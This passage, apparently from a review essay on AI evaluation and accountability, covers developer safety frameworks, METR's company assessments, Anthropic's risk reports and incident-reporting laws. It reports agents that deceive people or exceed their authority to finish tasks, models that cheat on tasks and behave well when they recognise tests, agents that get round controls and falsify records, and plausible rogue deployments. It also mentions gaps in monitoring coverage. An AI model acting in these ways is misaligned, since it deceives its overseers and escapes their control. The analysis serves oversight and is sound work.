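| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

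The paper dates the decline in environmental reporting from the third quarter of 2023, but most of it had happened by the start of that year, and reporting fell again in 2025. The early figures come from few reports, and new companies joined the sample later, so the average could have fallen even if no company had changed how it reported.

Comparisons within one company avoid that problem. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release, and the researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Interviews with ten people at developers suggest why. One said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become a "touchy subject". Another said bias was not a priority in the current political climate. These are the views of a few people, but they suggest that some developers choose not to publish what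 they could measure.

### Comparing safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will look for severe risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

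They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is a clever use of reading documents together, because it answers the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet. If one company has committed to something, others probably can too. The governance gap is the largest, perhaps because companies could copy governance from older industries, while nobody yet knows how best to analyse some of the risks.

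However, the ceiling is probably a little too high. Suppose that all 12 companies deserve 20 per cent on a criterion, but each score is ten points too high or too low at random. The average will still be close to 20, but the highest score will almost certainly be 30. Taking the highest score on each of 65 criteria therefore tends to select scores that are too generous. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptical reader can check the highest ones.

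The gaps that nearly all the companies share are more informative than the ranking. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and none reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. These gaps also make the other commitments hard to check, because outsiders have no stated limit to compare a company's risk against. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

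The scores measure written commitments, and a company may follow strict unpublished rules or ignore the ones it has published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is more cautious and describes what the policies share without grading them. That avoids arguments about how to weight 65 criteria, but it gives readers less help judging whether a policy is adequate. Both comparisons date from December 2025, so they do not cover changes developers made in 2026.

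### Why scores resist pooling

Two examples from 2026 show why a meta-analysis, which works well for many drug trials, can go badly wrong with AI evaluations.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, for example, how much the model can remember from earlier steps. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent using a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

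The first score helps to show how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, and the second shows what it can do with tools built for it. Their average, 81.3 per cent, measures neither. A meta-analysis weighted by precision would be even more misleading, because it would treat the difference between the two scores as random error when the harness caused it. If each score came from 1,000 independent tasks, the margin of error on 99.9 per cent would be far smaller than on the first score, so the combined score would be 99.7 per cent.

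The second example is about how evaluators decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon is lowest if those runs count as failures and highest if they count as successes. Leaving them out would usually give a figure in between.

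A reader who wants to know whether the model can be trusted with a long task should probably count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what it could do by any means available might not. METR had also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are very uncertain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

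Reviewers can sometimes pool the differences between models even when they can't pool the scores. Suppose one evaluator scores two models at 60 and 50 per cent, and another scores them at 80 and 71. The evaluators disagree about how good the models are, but agree that the first is better by nine or ten points. This works only if each evaluator tested both models the same way. If one harness suits the first model but not the second, the difference is no more reliable than the scores.

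Before combining evaluations, a reviewer should record the exact model version, harness, settings and scoring rule. The Evaluation Cards study shows that this information is usually missing.

### One assessor, four companies

Another solution is for a single assessor to examine several developers in the same way. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the assessments into regular public reports on the industry. Its first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The work had four stages:

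1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

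METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change as models improved.

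It also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to look as if they had. It identified no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The incidents of the following summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, some of which also involved agents stuck on a task, fit the first finding. Reading the reports together shows that the tendency appeared in several companies' models, both before and during those incidents, so it is unlikely to come from one company's mistake.

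### How much can readers compare?

METR examined all four companies in the same month and asked the same questions about each. This improves on comparing documents that the companies wrote about themselves at different times and for different purposes. However, METR benefited more than its readers did, because it tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and its public conclusions are mostly about the group. If three companies had excellent safeguards and one had poor ones, a reader might not be able to tell.

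METR also discloses that any company could leave the project without METR announcing it, at any point before approving the disclosure of its private information. A company with embarrassing results has the most reason to leave. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would still have covered four companies, but readers would have seen more favorable results than METR had.

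The companies could also redact or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It says no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. That concern also influenced its later report on OpenAI.

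All these pressures tend to make the report too kind to the companies, so they give little reason to doubt its unfavourable conclusion, that small rogue deployments were plausible. They give more reason to doubt its reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust. METR's own tests of the models support that conclusion, but METR also had to rely on what the companies told it about their safeguards.

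The Progress Report, which METR wrote for its supporters, praises the project for bounding the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may fairly describe METR's access to the models, but the Frontier Risk Report's own summary contains the caveats above and says that METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Different rights to publish

Anyone reading several evaluations together also needs to know who could have stopped each one from being published. Suppose outsiders complete 20 reviews, 10 favourable and 10 critical. If developers block 5 of the critical ones, a third of the published reviews will be critical instead of half, even if every review is accurate.

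Even with one company, Anthropic, METR has worked under several arrangements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company could redact private information, and METR could tell readers when it had. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

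In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without approval, subject to limited redactions. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, but those in the middle tier don't. Counting published reviews from all tiers together could therefore make the subjects covered by the lowest tier look safer than they are.

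### Has METR repeated the exercise?

In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026, but no repeat seems to have appeared by the end of November. METR's main company assessment that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered only one developer.

That assessment examined a narrower question in much more depth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Pooling scores this way is more defensible than averaging different organisations' results, because it follows one developer's models over time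 on one index.

Readers have to take much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

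The assessment also doesn't show whether Anthropic is typical. METR would need to examine the other three companies in the same way to find out. If they have also doubled their pace, the cause is probably something all four share, such as using AI to do AI research. If only Anthropic has, its own methods may explain the change.

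## Who checks whether AI developers act on findings?

GAO staff check at least once a year what an agency has done about each open recommendation. AI developers face much less follow-up. Several new laws require them to report serious incidents, but whether they act on an evaluator's criticism depends mostly on their own promises and on whether the evaluator checks again.

### What the laws require

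A law might make a developer report incidents, submit to an audit, or answer the auditor's recommendations. It might also make a regulator publish what many reports have in common. These are separate duties, and the AI laws of the EU, California and New York deal mainly with reporting. Sidhu and colleagues compare the events that developers must report:

| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
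| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

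New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. The EU's deadlines apply to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until at least December 2027. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Most of the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 would probably fall outside these definitions, since nobody is known to have died or been hurt. California's clause on deception comes closest to covering them, because OpenAI's agents got round the company's controls and some falsified records. But the clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is one and whether the agents had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A reviewer who relied only on legally required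 reports might therefore never see the best-documented AI failures of the year.

From January 2027, SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. This could become a useful synthesis, but if only two or three developers report anything in a year, the office may be able to include little more than a count without revealing who they are.

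SB 53 does not require AI developers to have an independent audit or respond to an auditor's recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to do both. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other measures it has taken. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but regulators get the full text. A European board also publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks.

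The platforms write the implementation reports themselves, so they are evidence of what a platform promises rather than what it has done. They are still valuable because they give the next year's auditor a list of promises to check.

### Did Anthropic answer METR's criticisms?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an example of follow-up that no law requires. They began in 2025 with a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called METR's review a pilot of a possible accountability process.

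According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic initially told METR that training put negligible pressure on Claude's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

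METR published two more reviews in 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March) covers Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May) covers one section of Anthropic's first general Risk Report, published in February. Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The table follows six of METR's points through these documents.

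| METR's point | First raised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude may behave well in tests because it recognises them | October 2025 | Still METR's main disagreement in March 2026, and still open after Anthropic revised that report |
| Anthropic should document more incidents and share them with reviewers | October 2025 | Anthropic disclosed several failures in August 2026 |
| Anthropic should specify which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a way that tests could refute | March 2026 | METR dropped the point after Anthropic's revision |
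| The safety case should depend on no other major developer using Claude at scale | March 2026, although Anthropic's 2025 report had included this condition | Still open after the revision |
| A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence about what Claude can do | March 2026 | The February Risk Report relied on the same survey, and METR repeated the criticism in May |
| Even without fully automating research, AI could speed it up dangerously | May 2026 | In August Anthropic said its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |

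The first row is the clearest case of a criticism Anthropic did not resolve. The survey is a less clear case because Anthropic had published both reports in February, before METR's March review came out, so it had little chance to respond. The condition about other developers is a different kind of problem, because Anthropic had satisfied METR on it in 2025 and then left it out. A register that marked it "closed" in 2025 would not have shown the omission.

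After Anthropic revised the sabotage report in March, METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. Many of these were objections to a particular sentence. Anthropic could answer such an objection by finding better evidence or by deleting the sentence, and METR's count doesn't distinguish between the two. METR had also withdrawn three minor issues because Anthropic answered them privately, but Anthropic put only one of those answers in its revised report.

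METR's handling of Anthropic's survey shows how hard it is to know when a finding has been resolved. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 40 per cent and at 1 per cent would have given the same answer.

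In the second version of its May review, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer, along with a minor issue, because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR (2026) said it would publish another update if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. This is a reasonable way to save time, but GAO would not close a recommendation until its staff had seen the correction.

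A review can also get credit for work it did not cause. In March METR recommended testing whether Anthropic's monitoring could be fooled, and two weeks later it published the results of such a test. The recommendation probably did not lead to the test, because METR explains that an Anthropic employee had begun that collaboration separately from METR's risk assessments.

All three reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. But in May, METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Coding the three reviews only as "agrees" would omit METR's reliance on evidence from outside the report.

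### The failure that METR's reviews did not cover

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure that the outlet considers the most serious in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use switched off the filters and the logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews could not have found the conversations.

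Anthropic then searched the transcripts with one of its own models, and its staff read 62 of the flagged conversations and 30 others. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still lowered its opinion of its earlier safety case. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low, and thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

METR's May review of the February Risk Report had explicitly left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR might not have found the gap even if it had reviewed them, since Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. But "METR reviewed the Risk Report" sounds as if METR reviewed all of it, so a register should record which sections a reviewer read.

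The August report also contains a review by Claude Mythos 5, which spent 24 minutes comparing a draft with Anthropic's internal records. The review criticised one section as more reassuring than the records justified, and objected that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A review by the developer's own model can't replace an independent one, but readers can check whether the next report addresses these specific criticisms.

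### A register of promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, sets out what each Risk Report must say about the previous one. Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally between reports, and any safety goals it missed. It also asks external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk. But the list of required contents doesn't include a reply to those recommendations, whereas European platforms must publish such replies.

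The policy requires an external review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether the models are highly capable. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also judge a report significantly redacted. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request a review since April. It had not done so when the August report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) thought it should request one next time.

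The register below covers several promises Anthropic made in 2026. Only the promise about embedded evaluators came after the summer's incidents. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's.

| Promise | Date | Public evidence | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | July policy | Reports in February and August | Any reader | Next report due by mid-February 2027 |
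| Report noteworthy changes in safeguards | July policy | The August report | Anthropic | Continuing; outsiders can't see what Anthropic leaves out |
| Obtain an external review of significantly redacted reports on highly capable models | July policy | Anthropic's statement in August that its research was not yet twice as fast | Mostly Anthropic | Apparently not triggered in August |
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects | Safety roadmap, by April | Anthropic's announcement on 2 April | Anthropic | Reported as met, then replaced with more detailed goals |
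| Admit embedded evaluators | September | Access for six METR employees in October, and METR's assessment in November | METR | Begun |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. "Match" is too vague to check, so a register should list the pledge as open until OpenAI names the evaluator and discloses how many people it admitted, what they could see, and whether they could publish without permission. Otherwise, OpenAI could admit one person for a week and truthfully report that it had embedded an evaluator.

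Exact wording matters just as much when a company revises its promises. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which it said better tracked the threat. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to such people but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better guide to the danger, but a register that recorded only "threshold not crossed" would hide the possibility that the models had crossed the old one.

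Some promises have legal force. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow the safety framework the law requires it to publish. However, Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so the state may not be able to enforce every promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports and roadmaps as more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

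### Public tracking or confidential reporting?

The main argument for a public register is that it shows when developers have not acted on a finding. Anyone can see that METR raised the problem of Claude recognising tests in October 2025 and again in March 2026, because METR published both reviews. Publishing a failure can also help other companies. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap in its filters partly so that other developers would check for the same mistake.

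But a public register may make the most candid companies look worse than the rest. Zvi was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic had volunteered so much in August. Suppose two developers each find 20 problems and fix 16. One publishes all 20, and the other publishes only five of those it has fixed. The register will show four open problems for the first and none for the second, although both have fixed the same number. After a few unfavourable headlines, the first may decide to publish less.

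Publishing a finding before the developer has fixed it can also help an attacker. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic increase its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Readers can use that figure to judge the safeguards, but a would-be saboteur can also learn from it that most sessions go unwatched. Delaying publication until the weakness is fixed would reduce this risk, although a developer could then keep a finding secret by never fixing it.

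Developers may also get credit in a register for meeting the wording of a commitment without achieving its purpose. Anthropic could meet its goal of launching research projects even if the projects produced nothing. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises on paper that it won't follow. Penalising every revised promise would discourage that honesty, so the register should show the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

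Confidential reporting could preserve some of this candour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and identifies design choices such as whether the people reporting stay anonymous, whether a regulator receives the reports, and whether to include near misses. NASA's aviation reporting system is a useful model because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details before sharing reports. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI near misses.

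Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, where a handful of companies build the most advanced models and an unusual incident may reveal which company was involved. The body receiving the reports could instead publish figures that reveal little about any one case. It might announce that it had received 40 findings and verified fixes for 25, and that 15 were still open, five of them for more than a year. Readers would not learn what those five findings were, but they could ask why the fixes were taking so long. The body would also need the right to inspect fixes, since otherwise it would have to rely on the developers' word.
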